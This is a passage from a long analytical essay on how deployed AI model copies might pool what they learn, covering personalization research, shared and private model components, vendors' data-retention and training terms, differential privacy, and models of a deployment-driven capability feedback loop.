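LINEUP, with eight private numbers, thus did better on every task than the system with 4.19 million, but those eight numbers contributed little. On movie tags, LINEUP beat the unpersonalized model by 17.5 points, and 16.4 of those came from the shared components alone. Choosing among random components instead of the ones suggested by the user's history cut accuracy from 63.4% to 49.7%. The history is therefore an important private part of the system, although the count of eight doesn't include it.

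Eight numbers also have very little room for facts. At 16 bits each, they hold 128 bits, slightly more than one of Hinton's 100-bit sentences. That is enough to place a user within a range of tastes that the shared components already cover, but not enough to store a firm's list of suppliers, its freight rule and the terms of a secret discount.

### Updating the private part as a customer changes

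LINEUP's tests gave each user a fixed history, but a customer's needs change over months of work. *Beyond Retrieval* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a system called TAP-PER that can keep learning. It gives each user a private prefix of about 32,000 numbers, which the model processes before the request as if they were extra words. For each request, a shared network adds a temporary prefix drawn from the user's past records, and it tends to favour recent ones.

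TAP-PER first trained on the earlier half of each user's history, then received the rest in five batches. Updating the private prefix together with the shared parts scored within about a point of retraining from scratch on all the data. Updating only the private prefix worked well for writing the titles of research papers, where users had an average of 443 past records. It helped much less with movie tags, where they averaged 56 and each batch contained only five or six. As with the invoices, a private part can learn by itself from a long record, but a user with a short record needs lessons drawn from others.

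The shared parts helped even with users the system had never trained on. For those users, TAP-PER set the private prefix to zero and used the shared network to process their history. When the task was generating paper titles, this raised a measure of overlap with the real title from 0.480 to 0.535. Training a prefix on only one or two examples could be unstable, so it was better to wait for more.

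*WASP* (Xie, Liao and colleagues, 2026) avoids training anything for the individual user. One shared network takes a user's new interactions and a stored summary of the old ones, and generates new weights for that user's adapter. An update took 62 to 162 milliseconds in the paper's tests. Once a history reached 20,000 tokens, retraining a private adapter on all of it needed more than 100 times as much computation. The summary and adapter together take up 8.7 megabytes per user, about as much as one of the private adapters in the LINEUP comparison, so WASP mainly saves computation rather than storage.

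WASP pools skill at learning about a person. It trains a shared network on thousands of users' histories to identify which details matter and how an adapter should change in response. A new user's data can then stay on that user's own device.

Xie and colleagues tested whether WASP could update some of a user's preferences without losing others. Simulated users said which of four film genres they liked, then reversed some of these preferences and left others unmentioned. WASP followed 100% of the reversals and kept 99.7% of the unmentioned preferences. A private adapter retrained on the full history scored 51% and 65%, and guessing would give 50%. But the shared network was trained on 96,000 examples of the same kind of change, with yes-or-no answers. On real product reviews and research abstracts, regular updates improved the scores by less than a point compared with a version that didn't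 update.

They also tested WASP with either the right user's history or a stranger's. Across ten tasks, the right history did at least as well as both the stranger's history and no personalization in only 58% of cases. Some of the gains from personalization may therefore come from learning about the task rather than the user.

### Knowing a person's taste and knowing a job

These experiments mostly test whether a model can predict a user's choices or imitate their style, so the user's past behaviour is the right answer by definition. If someone always tags films oddly, the model should too. But at work, a customer's past behaviour may be wrong. A model that imitated firm B's records perfectly would learn to skip the reconciliation.

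The tasks are also short. A model that chooses a movie tag or writes a headline doesn't have to use software, recover from its own mistakes or work for days before anyone judges the result. A job also involves many separate facts and procedures, some of which come up only once a year. The results for LINEUP, TAP-PER and WASP don't show that a small private part could hold a year's experience of closing one firm's accounts.

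ShareMem's tests come closer to learning a job, because its agents used websites, placed orders and wrote code. They also showed the smallest gains from sharing once agents had to learn from their own attempts. The experiments therefore support small private parts for style and preference, but the best evidence still favours private notes for learning a job.

### When each arrangement is the best choice

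**One model for everyone** is best when most lessons are general, each customer has little data, and the context can supply what is specific to each customer. It is also by far the easiest option to check. If testing a new version takes an hour, testing 10,000 private versions takes 10,000 hours. Small customers gain the most, since a café with six invoices could never train a good bookkeeping model of its own.

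A good average can hide a customer whom the model serves badly. Suppose firm D's clients take a full week longer to pay than the fleet average. With ten invoices, the copy's expected squared error is 0.4 using firm D's own average and 1.0 using the fleet's. The mix that is best for most firms gives 0.656, so even partial pooling serves firm D worse than its own average would. If differences between firms follow a normal distribution, about 16 firms in 10,000 would be at least this far from the average in either direction.

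**A separate model for each customer** makes sense for a large customer that is unusual in this way and has plenty of its own feedback. A national hospital group might produce more sessions in a week than a thousand cafés, and few of the cafés' lessons would help it. The web test suggests that such a customer would lose little by learning alone. False lessons from other firms also couldn't reach its model, and its contract might forbid sharing anyway. Cursor plans to specialise its coding models by organisation, which would suit a software company with thousands of programmers much better than one with five.

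Even a separate model normally starts from the common one, so it benefits from the original training. The expense comes when the developer releases a better base model, because somebody then has to train and test every private version again or leave customers on the old one. A company with 20 large customers could manage this, but one with 10,000 small ones probably couldn't.

**A shared core with private parts** is easiest to justify when a job mixes lessons of different kinds, as most jobs do. Suppose the bookkeeper has to estimate ten quantities for each firm, with ten observations of each and a noise variance of 4, as before. Nine of the quantities are the same at every firm, and the tenth varies between firms with a variance of 10.

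| Arrangement | Error on nine general quantities | Error on one local quantity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| A separate model for each firm | 3.6 | 0.4 | 4 |
| Shared core with a private part | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

For any one quantity, mixing can at best halve the error of the better simple option. But a company that must choose one option for the whole model gets some quantities badly wrong, and here the shared core has about a tenth of the error of separate models. The theorem by Chen and colleagues doesn't rule this out because it holds only up to constant factors, and they note that more sophisticated methods may do better in practice.

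The private part can combine several forms. For the bookkeeper, the shared weights could hold the skill of spotting doctored invoices, and shared notes could describe the fault in the tax portal. Firm A's private notes would hold its freight rule, and a few private numbers might capture how its manager likes letters to sound. Unlike notes, private weights have to fit the core, so frequent updates to the core could mean refitting every customer's adapter, prefix or code each time.

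The company also has to know which lessons are general, which it can estimate by comparing customers. If firms' ten-invoice averages have a variance of 0.5 and noise accounts for 0.4 of that, real differences between firms account for the remaining 0.1. The company can't estimate this 0.1 from any single firm's data, so it has to look at many customers' data together before it can know what it should keep private.

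## Who is allowed to learn from whose work

A company can compare its customers in this way only if it is allowed to read their sessions, and often it isn't. For the AI bookkeeper, two contracts matter. The contract between each firm and the software company that built the bookkeeper determines whether notes from firm A may reach firm B. The contract between the software company and the supplier of the underlying model determines whether the supplier may use the sessions to train the weights that everybody uses.

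### What the companies' terms allow

In August 2025, Anthropic began asking people on its consumer plans whether it could train on their chats and coding sessions. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) gave existing users until October 8 to choose. After that date, they had to choose before they could keep using Claude. Anthropic keeps the data for up to five years if the user agrees and for 30 days otherwise. Terms.Law, a site that compares vendors' terms, classes this as opt-out, meaning training is on unless the user turns it off.

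According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, even when the setting is on, the company doesn't train on incognito chats, or on files from connected services such as Google Drive unless the user copies them into the conversation. A user can turn the setting off later, but Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* explains that their data will remain in training runs already in progress and in models that have finished training.

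The default is the opposite for businesses. The commercial version of Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* rules out training on their sessions unless they opt in. A business can do so through Anthropic's Development Partner Program. It can also opt in unintentionally, because Anthropic may train on a session that someone submits as feedback or a bug report. If firm C used Claude directly and its manager reported that Claude kept flagging a correct invoice as an error, the report could put the secret discount into the training data.

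The table sets Anthropic's terms beside those of three other companies, which I date because such terms change often.

| Company and date of terms | Individuals' sessions | Businesses' sessions | How long the company keeps them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2026 | Trains unless the user opts out | No training by default | Consumers: up to 5 years with training on, 30 days with it off. Developers' interface (API): usually 30 days |
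| OpenAI, 2025 | Trains unless the user opts out | No training by default | Deleted and temporary chats: usually 30 days. API: usually 30 days |
| Google, 2025 | May train on Gemini chats while the activity setting is on, as it is by default | Workspace: no training outside the customer's organisation without permission | Gemini chats: 18 months by default, up to 3 years if a human reviewer has seen them |
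| Cursor, 2025 | May train unless the user turns on Privacy Mode | Privacy Mode on by default for teams | With Privacy Mode on, outside model suppliers keep nothing |

AI companies train on individuals' data unless they opt out, but on business data only if the business opts in. A shared model can therefore learn more easily from personal uses, such as planning holidays, than from the workplaces where most job knowledge is. Cursor said in 2025 that about half its users had Privacy Mode on, so its live training probably drew more on individual programmers than on large engineering teams.

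Retention periods limit pooling too. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* gives 30 days as the normal limit for API sessions, with exceptions for legal and safety reasons. Some customers negotiate zero data retention, in which case Anthropic doesn't keep the sessions for even that long. If an auditor finds a mistake nine months later, Anthropic will usually have no session left to learn from, even if the customer would now allow it.

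### Learning across users and within one user

In *Data-Enabled Learning, Network Effects, and Competitive Advantage* (2023), the economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright distinguish two ways a product can improve with use. In across-user learning, a vendor pools data from many customers and improves the product for all of them, as when a bookkeeper learns to warn every firm about the tax portal. In within-user learning, the vendor uses each customer's data to improve the product for that customer alone, as when the bookkeeper remembers firm A's freight rule.

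Suppose one vendor's AI bookkeeper serves 10,000 firms and a newcomer's serves 100. With across-user learning, the established product is better for every firm, even one that has never bought either, so it attracts more customers and learns more from them. Buyers also have to guess what other buyers will do, since a product that everyone leaves will stop improving.

With within-user learning, the newcomer is at no disadvantage when it approaches a firm that has used neither product, but firm A is much harder to win. If the old bookkeeper's knowledge of firm A saves five hours a month, and the newcomer would close that gap steadily over six months, switching would give firm A about 15 hours of extra work. The newcomer has to make up for that with a lower price or a better product. Vendors therefore have good reason to compete hardest for customers who haven't used any vendor's product.

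Either advantage lasts longer when there is more to learn. In a 2020 article for *Harvard Business Review*, Hagiu and Wright give the example of a smart thermostat, which needs only a few days to learn a household's habits, so a rival's thermostat soon catches up. The tax portal is similar, because one good report is enough. With rare kinds of fraud, though, the ten-thousandth customer may still add something new.

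Firm A could take lessons stored as text notes to another vendor, but not lessons stored in its private adapter. A firm that wants to keep several vendors as options therefore has a reason to prefer notes, even where an adapter would work a little better.

### Why firms might keep their experience to themselves

Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that much of the knowledge an economy depends on is local and scattered among the people who use it. If that is still true, the data AI developers most lack is in firms' internal procedures, financial models and records of finished work. A firm that let a vendor train on these would help the vendor sell the same skill to the firm's rivals, which might shrink the firm's own margins.

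If this argument is right, firms will pool freely among their own copies and hardly at all with other firms. A bank could merge what its departments' copies have learned. Fifty independent accounting offices would probably never agree to pool their sessions, but an investor who bought them all could order them to. Pooling therefore gives firms a new reason to combine. Firms might also sell each other selected notes or trained models, though such a market is still speculative.

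The argument is much stronger for some lessons than for others. Firm A loses almost nothing if its rivals also learn about the missing tax-code column, because everyone saves the same hour. But a lender's method for spotting borrowers whom other lenders wrongly reject is valuable mainly because the other lenders don't have it.

### Did businesses avoid Fable over data retention?

People who expect firms to hoard what they know can point to Claude Fable 5, the strongest model on the market when Anthropic released it in June 2026. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* required 30-day retention of every prompt and output, including those from organisations with zero-retention agreements. The claim is that most businesses gave up the stronger model rather than accept the retention requirement.

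Some organizations did hold back from using Claude Fable 5 because of its data retention requirement. Microsoft was one large case, reported within days of the release in *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns* (Hale, 2026). Fortune (2026) pointed out that Fable lacked the zero retention Anthropic had offered health-care customers. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, wrote that banks, health-care providers and law firms had been unable to adopt Fable. Anthropic accepts that many firms found the requirement difficult.

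The spending figures are harder to interpret. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, which uses payment data from American businesses, found that Fable made up 6% of the tokens they bought from Anthropic in its first month of data and 11.4% of their spending there, so a Fable token cost about twice the average for Anthropic's other models. OpenAI's flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, made up 25% of OpenAI's tokens. Ramp attributed Fable's smaller share to price and didn't mention retention. Nusca (2026), in *Has corporate AI spend reached an inflection point?*, also stressed that Anthropic's Opus 5 came close to Fable at half the price.

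Ramp's chief economist, Ara Kharazian, did name retention as a further obstacle in the *Financial Times* article *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users*. The article attributes the retention rule to the Trump administration, whereas Anthropic presents it as its own safety policy. By the time of the article, Opus 5 had overtaken Fable in business spending, but this doesn't show how much retention mattered. Opus 5 dropped the retention rule, but it also cost half as much per token, set off about 85% fewer safety blocks and beat Fable on two benchmarks, according to a West Virginia University newsletter (2026).

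Retention kept some large and regulated firms away, but price explains the overall figures at least as well. The episode also doesn't show firms protecting their know-how from rivals. GitHub (2026), which offered Fable in its coding assistant, told customers that Anthropic would not train on the retained data, so no lessons from it would have entered the shared weights. Firms that refused the 30-day retention were refusing to let an outside company hold their sessions.

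The reasons firms gave Anthropic fit this reading. In Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, from September, firms say they must notify their own customers about each new company that holds data, rewrite contracts, and obey rules about who may see legal or medical material. Anthropic responded by leaving the records in the customer's own cloud account, running automated checks for misuse there, and sending any warnings to the customer's staff. Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, reported on November 23 that enterprise customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. Anthropic's *API and data retention* still lists the 30-day rule as the standard for these models unless Anthropic authorises an exception. The new arrangement makes Fable easier to buy but leaves the sessions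 scattered across customers' accounts, where nobody can train one model on all of them.

### The case for sharing, and why a firm may still refuse

Anthropic tells consumers that sharing their chats leads to "better models for all users". The same argument could appeal to a business, which would share its own lessons in exchange for everyone else's.

Suppose each of 10,000 firms has one lesson worth $1 to every other firm, and sharing it costs $100 in legal work and risk. If all of them share, each gains $9,999 from the others and comes out $9,899 ahead. But because the vendor gives every customer the same weights, a firm that withholds its lesson while the others share still gets the $9,999 and saves the $100. Every firm has this incentive, and if they all act on it, no lessons get shared.

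A vendor could persuade firms to let it learn from their work by offering a discount or early use of new models. For consumers, a cheaper method is to turn sharing on by default and let them opt out, since many never change a setting.

The gains are also uneven. In ShareMem's web test, sharing helped users who had no experience of a website and did almost nothing for those who already had plenty. A national chain of bakeries would similarly contribute the most and gain the least, so it would be the first to leave, making the pool less useful to the small cafés that remained. The vendor's case is convincing for a café with six invoices and a lesson about the tax portal, but weak for the chain, especially for anything that gives the chain an edge over its competitors.

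### Firm C's discount without firm C's name

Companies often try to make sharing acceptable by removing identifying information. Anthropic separates consumer chats from identifiers such as email addresses before using them, and filters or obscures sensitive data, but a business secret can remain in the chats after both steps.

Suppose firm C buys flour from a mill at a secret 18% discount from the list price. The software company deletes firm C's name from every session and trains the shared weights on the rest. Firm B uses the same mill, and the next time its copy of the model drafts an order, it suggests asking for 18% off. Firm B doesn't know who gets the discount, but it has learned the size of the discount, which firm C and the mill had agreed to keep secret.

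Deleting the mill's name as well may not help. If only one bakery in the region buys 40 tonnes of rye flour a month, anyone in the trade could identify both the bakery and the mill. The company could also delete the quantities and prices, but then other copies would learn little from the sessions about checking invoices. The company would do better to share only the general lesson that a copy should look for special terms with a supplier before it flags a low price as an error.

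### Access rules and training on the device

Access rules can keep the discount inside firm C's own notes, but they become harder to apply when a program combines notes from several firms. A summary of sessions from firms A, B and C may contain something from each. Under the cautious rule, a person or copy may read the summary only if it may read all the sources, and no one at the three firms may. Someone at the software company therefore has to inspect the summary and release it before any of it can reach them. That reviewer has to know what firm C agreed with the mill to recognise that an ordinary-looking price is a secret.

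Another option is to train where the data already is. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LOCAL*, built a system that lets an agent answer its user and train its own adapters on a single graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. A model with 7 billion weights takes up about 13.5 gigabytes, and everything else, including training, has to fit in the rest. The system gives the user's requests priority and trains in short bursts when the card is free. It also records which adapter version produced each saved intermediate result, because updating an adapter makes its earlier results invalid.

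In tests, the system completed 34 adapter updates, and its 95th-percentile wait was a third as long as when the card took jobs in order of arrival. These figures measure speed and don't show that the agent got better at its work. Still, a firm could run such a system in its own office without sending its sessions to anyone.

Training on the device protects firm C because nothing is pooled. If the firm then sends its weight changes to a vendor for federated averaging, some of the risk returns, because the changes are computed from its sessions. Zhu, Liu and Han showed in *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019) that an attacker can sometimes reconstruct training examples from the gradients.

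### Differential privacy

Differential privacy puts a limit on how much anyone could learn about one participant from the result of the training. Let D and D′ be two collections of sessions that are identical except that one includes firm C's and the other doesn't. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair, whichever way round, and every set S of possible results,

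Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The probabilities come from random noise that the method deliberately adds. A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ is a tiny allowance for cases where the main limit fails.

If ε = 1 and δ is ignored, adding firm C's sessions to the training data can raise the model's chance of suggesting the 18% discount from 1% to at most 2.7%. This limit applies to anything the model could learn only from firm C, whether or not it is secret, because the definition compares training with and without that one firm. Adding three firms' sessions can multiply the chance of a suggestion by up to e³, or about 20, instead of e. For ten firms the maximum factor is about 22,000, so the guarantee still allows the model to learn lessons that many firms support.

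A developer usually protects each customer's privacy by capping the length of that customer's gradient and adding noise to the sum of all the gradients. Suppose the cap is 1 and the noise in any one direction has a standard deviation of 10. A lesson from one firm moves the sum by at most 1 and disappears in the noise, but the same lesson from 1,000 firms can move it by 1,000. A large fleet can therefore have privacy while losing less of what it learns than a small one would, as long as its customers have lessons in common.

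Training a whole language model this way still lowers its accuracy substantially. In 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion weights, trained with ε of at most 2 and δ of about one in nine billion. It answered about 11% of questions correctly on the trivia test TriviaQA, against about 40% for Google's ordinary Gemma 3 of the same size. The gap was much smaller on a test of everyday physical reasoning, about 68% against 74%. The two models' training also differed in other ways, so privacy may not explain the whole gap, but it makes sense that private training would hurt recall of isolated facts most. Google judged VaultGemma roughly comparable to ordinary models from five years earlier.

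Even that guarantee wouldn't cover firm C, because it protects each sequence of 1,024 tokens rather than each customer. The discount appears on every invoice from the mill, and after thirty invoices in separate sequences the permitted factor is e⁶⁰, which is too large to give any protection in practice. To protect firm C, the software company would have to treat all of the firm's sessions as one unit, cap their combined influence and accept a greater loss of accuracy.

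The pool would lose some of its most useful lessons if it only limited each firm's influence. That method can't distinguish a new kind of fraud seen at one firm from a secret discount. The other firms would hear about the fraud only if someone at the firm that caught it decided to tell them.

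## Whether wider deployment makes capability grow faster

If a company were allowed to merge most of what its copies learned, and could do it well, its model would improve, attract more work, and learn more from that work. In June 2025, Patel argued that this loop could produce a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion", because copies would do different jobs across the economy while the merged model in effect learned all of them at once. Patel wrote that the model "might functionally become a superintelligence quite rapidly", even without further progress in algorithms.

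The claim assumes that models can already learn on the job as well as people do, which would itself be a large advance in algorithms. Patel gave that an even chance of happening by 2032. Even then, a loop in which each improvement helps produce the next will slow down if each round of lessons adds less than the one before.

### How Patel revised the claim

Patel later came to expect more gradual progress. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) compares continual learning with models' ability to pick up a task from what they have just read. GPT-3 showed how powerful that ability could be, but developers went on improving it for years. Patel expected AI companies to release something they called continual learning in 2026, but thought reaching the human level might take another five to ten years. Patel also expected rivals to work out how an early version functioned and soon copy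 it, so the first company to make progress wouldn't pull far ahead.

Patel also expected diminishing returns. The first thousand copies of an AI consultant would each learn a great deal, the next thousand would learn less, and the millionth might see nothing important that the others had missed. Patel suggested that the gains might follow a power law in the number of copies, so that each tenfold increase in copies multiplies them by the same factor. The AI researcher Beren Millidge had suggested in conversation that specialised agents would bring their lessons back to a "hive mind model", which would distil them in batches.

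In 2026, Patel became bolder about timing. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* imagines that by the end of 2027 models will improve mainly through experience in use rather than training before release. This scenario fits the earlier forecasts only if crude versions of continual learning can already drive most of the improvement. Others had expected faster progress. According to Transformer, the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas predicted that continual learning would be solved satisfactorily in 2026. Late that year, the big products still stored what they learned as text.

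### What a larger fleet discovers

A simple model of work produces the kind of power law that Patel guessed at. Suppose each session presents one situation, and the i-th most common situation has probability 0.61/i², where 0.61 makes the probabilities add up to 1. The most common situation accounts for 61% of sessions, the tenth for 0.6% and the hundredth for 0.006%. After n sessions, the fleet has probably encountered every situation with a probability well above 1/n, and few with a probability well below it. The probability falls to 1/n at about i = 0.78√n, so the number of situations encountered grows with the square root of n. Adding up each situation's chance of having come up at least once gives a more exact figure of 1.38√n. The chance that the next session presents a new situation is about 0.69/√n.

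| Sessions so far | Distinct situations met | Chance that the next one is unfamiliar | Chance that a job with 1,000 situations holds no surprises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 138 | 0.69% | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,382 | 0.069% | 50% |
| 100,000,000 | 13,820 | 0.0069% | 93% |

With a hundred times as many sessions, the fleet meets about ten times as many different situations and unfamiliar ones become ten times rarer, so it learns less and less from each extra session. Rare situations can still matter, as the last column of the table shows. A copy that has to handle a thousand situations without help would almost always meet an unfamiliar one if the fleet had learned from 10,000 sessions, but rarely if it had learned from 100 million. The fleet's experience could make long, unsupervised jobs practical fairly suddenly, even though the number of known situations grows slowly. A reader who replied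 to the December essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site argued similarly that automating all of AI research is probably worth far more than automating 90 to 99% of it.

These figures depend on how quickly rare situations get rarer. If the frequency of the i-th most common situation falls as 1/iˢ, with s above 1, the number of distinct situations grows as n^(1/s), where n is the number of sessions. A hundred times as many sessions then include 4.6 times as many distinct situations if s = 3, and 66 times as many if s = 1.1. The same reader expects research and physical work to have such long tails that even the billionth copy would see something important. Patel and the reader in effect disagree about s. A company could estimate s for a particular job by counting how often its copies encounter a new situation.

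### An illustrative model of the feedback loop

Let A be a model's capability, and suppose deployment is proportional to Aᵍ. Suppose also that capability grows at a rate proportional to (deployment)ʳ × A⁻ᵇ. A high g means that customers flock to a slightly better model, a low r means that extra copies add little, and a high b means that improvement gets harder as the model gets better. Combining the two assumptions gives

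dA/dt = k A^(gr − b),

where k sets the overall speed. If gr − b equals 1, growth is exponential. If it is below 1, growth is slower than exponential, and if it is above 1, A reaches infinity in a finite time, which is what an explosion means in this model. The table starts from A = 1 and sets k at 1 per year.

| g | r | b | gr − b | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
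| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.1 | 8.0 | 17 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.25 | 12 | 36 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 2.7 | 148 | 22,026 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 4 | infinite (after 2 years) | infinite |

None of these numbers is an estimate, and capability has no natural unit. This growth model is useful only for working out what explosive growth would require. With g = 1, r = 0.5 and b = 0, capability grows with the square of time, which is fast but not explosive.

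Even that case is optimistic, because it assumes a steady supply of new situations. Suppose the fleet faces a fixed list of situations whose frequencies fall as 1/i², and capability is the number it has met and learned to handle. Each session becomes less likely to bring anything new as capability grows, which corresponds to r = 1 and b = 1. With g = 1, capability then grows linearly. For a list whose frequencies fall as 1/iˢ, the loop explodes only if g is greater than s. If s = 2, this means deployment must more than quadruple each time capability doubles.

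That might happen for a while. If a model became reliable enough for firms to leave it unsupervised, demand could rise much more than fourfold. But the amount of work is finite, so deployment stops growing once copies are doing all of it. After that, capability grows linearly if b is zero and more slowly if b is positive.

Learning how to learn could also cause an explosion. Another reader of the December essay suggested that practice in enough different settings might teach a model to pick up new jobs faster. Each lesson would then make the next one easier, so b would be negative. With g = 1 and r = 0.5, growth is exponential at b = −0.5, and any lower value of b gives an explosion. A developer could test for this effect by checking whether models trained in more settings learn unfamiliar tasks faster after deployment.

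### Copies that behave alike

Identical copies still meet different situations, because bakeries, hospitals and shipping firms send them different files. But given the same broken file, most copies will probably attempt the same repair, so the fleet may repeatedly confirm that one method works and never discover a better one.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured how much language models repeat themselves. They asked 25 models the same 100 open-ended questions and collected 50 answers to each question from each model. They scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with identical answers scoring 1. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to a question was above 0.8.

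Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) objected in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that a score of 0.8 is less remarkable than it looks. Among pairs of answers to the same question that contained different ideas, 20 to 32% also scored above 0.8. They also found that changing the prompt reliably produced more varied answers. But when they asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the 750 answers compared time to a river.

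*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) adds a comparison with people, which the original study lacked. It covers 23 models and 13 languages, and in every language the models' answers were more alike than people's. Two answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.857, compared with 0.750 for answers from different models. A company would therefore get more variety by using a second model than by running another copy of the first.

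A large fleet can partly make up for this. If a copy tries an unusual repair once in a thousand attempts, a million attempts across the fleet will include about a thousand. But a larger fleet still won't find a repair that no copy would ever try, and customers may not want their bookkeeper to experiment.

Copies also gain less from working on a problem together when they are alike. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* that two different agents could match or beat 16 identical ones, although the study used small models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They explain the result by counting independent lines of reasoning. If each line has a 30% chance of supplying evidence the others missed, two lines leave 0.7² = 49% of the original uncertainty and 16 leave 0.3%. Sixteen copies that all reason the same way count as one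 line, so they leave 70%.

Shared notes don't automatically stop copies from duplicating work. In an example from *Stateless Language Agents* (2026), two agents were improving the same software. Within 13 minutes, both had built the same two features, and the second version of each added nothing to the best score. One agent had posted a note claiming a feature, but the other had last checked the notes before that one was posted.

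Accumulated experience can even make agents explore less. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on long problems such as a programming contest. With the same total budget, four agents in parallel did better than one on three of four tasks, but their progress usually slowed. As their records grew, agents reasoned less and made smaller edits. In one test, letting a stalled team of four continue for another 30 attempts per agent improved its score by 1.4%. Discarding everything except the best solution and starting four fresh agents from it improved the score by 9.2%, at about 60% of the cost. These figures are averages of only three runs each, and the gains varied a lot. Still, the results suggest that a fleet should sometimes give a few copies the current best procedure without the history behind it.

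Patel expects AI minds to become more diverse once they learn from different experience. That would be true of models from different companies, or of copies that keep private weights. But a company that merges its copies every night would remove much of the variety they had developed that day.

### Results that take time, and chips that run out

More copies can collect results in parallel, but they can't make a particular result arrive sooner. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that this makes real-world practice the main limit on progress. The internet holds a vast record of actual programming work, but for most other jobs it holds descriptions and advice. Reed compares learning from these to learning chess from commentary instead of games. Simulation can't always supply the missing experience, because some of the information doesn't exist yet. For example, nobody knows how customers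 will respond to a new product until someone offers it to them.

Reed therefore agrees with Patel that AI will have to learn from wide deployment, but expects the process to be laborious and expensive. The essay presents an argument without measurements, and Reed warns that it makes "bombastic claims", but its point about time is hard to avoid. Suppose the bookkeeper's developer wants to find out which checks prevent serious mistakes, and each audit takes nine months. If each trial depends on the results of the one before, ten trials take seven and a half years, however many firms the fleet serves.

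A large fleet can shorten trial and error when the developer knows the options in advance. Ten yes-or-no choices about which checks to include make 1,024 possible procedures, and with enough firms the developer could try them all in one nine-month round. That doesn't work when the next thing to try depends on a surprise in the last result. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo makes a similar distinction in a comment on *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He thinks a fleet could need a thousand times as much data as a person and still learn a new job faster, because tens of thousands of copies would be collecting it. He makes an exception for winning a war, since nobody can send a thousand copies into a thousand different wars.

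Computing power limits the number of copies. Patel estimates that AI companies use 30 to 50% of their computing power to run models for users. If they used all of it for this, they could run only two to 3.3 times as many copies, and would have none left for training. Under the square-root rule, those copies would reveal 1.4 to 1.8 times as many situations. To run more copies than that, companies would need more chips or more efficient software, and Patel's claim was supposed to hold without that kind of software progress.

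In a comment on Patel's original essay, Greenblatt accepts that a model able to learn on the job might become superintelligent, but says this could be slow if learning from few examples takes a great deal of computing. He estimates that a human brain performs about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime and expects single training runs to reach 10²⁷, enough for roughly 3,300 lifetimes. If a model could learn as efficiently as the best people while using only as much computing as a brain, existing hardware would already be enough to make it vastly superhuman. Greenblatt concludes that AI must either keep learning less from each example than people do or use more computing on each one.

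### Lessons that stay local

In the feedback model, every lesson adds to general ability, but many lessons, such as firm A's freight rule, help at only one firm. If only a tenth of lessons are general, k falls to a tenth of its value and any given rise in capability takes ten times as long. The rise from 1 to 36 in the quadratic case would take a century instead of a decade, and even longer if businesses withheld their sessions.

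A low share of general lessons doesn't by itself turn an explosive loop into a slow one, because the outcome depends on gr − b. But the share may fall over time. The fleet will first learn how tax portals, invoices and bank statements work. Later lessons will increasingly concern the habits of individual firms, which raises b.

### Other routes to the same improvement

Nathan Lambert argued on the site Interconnects in 2025 that Patel had misdiagnosed the problem, and that models fall short at work largely because nobody gives them the relevant records. All the writing on Lambert's own site came to about 500,000 tokens, by GPT-5 Pro's estimate, which could already fit in an existing model's context. He expected larger contexts, better memory systems and ordinary scaling to produce something "indistinguishable" from human learning on the job, without any new method of updating weights.

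Experiments by Mirtaheri and colleagues give Lambert some support, since putting records in their agents' context raised the success rate much more than updating the weights did. If Lambert is right, a firm can get most of the benefit from its own records, and the number of copies the vendor has deployed matters much less. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Zvi Mowshowitz similarly suspects that users could get far more out of existing models if they put as much effort into them as they put into training an employee.

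**Developers can also pass experience on by training new models.** A million copies could each work for a week, and a month later the developer could train a new model on the best of their records. This would pool what the copies had learned, even though each copy's weights stayed fixed while it was in service.

Pooling experience from deployed copies makes a model more capable only if the records contain information that the model hasn't already learned. Suppose a model gives each possible next token x a probability p(x), and the developer trains it on an unlimited sample of its own writing. If q(x) is the probability after training, the average error is −Σ p(x) log q(x), which is lowest when q = p. The model starts at that point, so training doesn't change it. If the developer samples only the more likely tokens, training raises their probability, even where they are mistakes, without adding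 any information. New information has to come from outside the model, such as from a bank statement, an experiment or a customer's complaint. Deployment provides a lot of it, but a developer can also get it by paying experts and running tests.

**AI research done by AI may matter more than either.** Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, describe feedback loops in which AI improves its own software, chip design, and chip production. In the software loop, better AI does better research, which leads to better AI. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* weighs this feedback against an opposing effect, that researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first. The model above has a similar balance between growing deployment and familiar situations.

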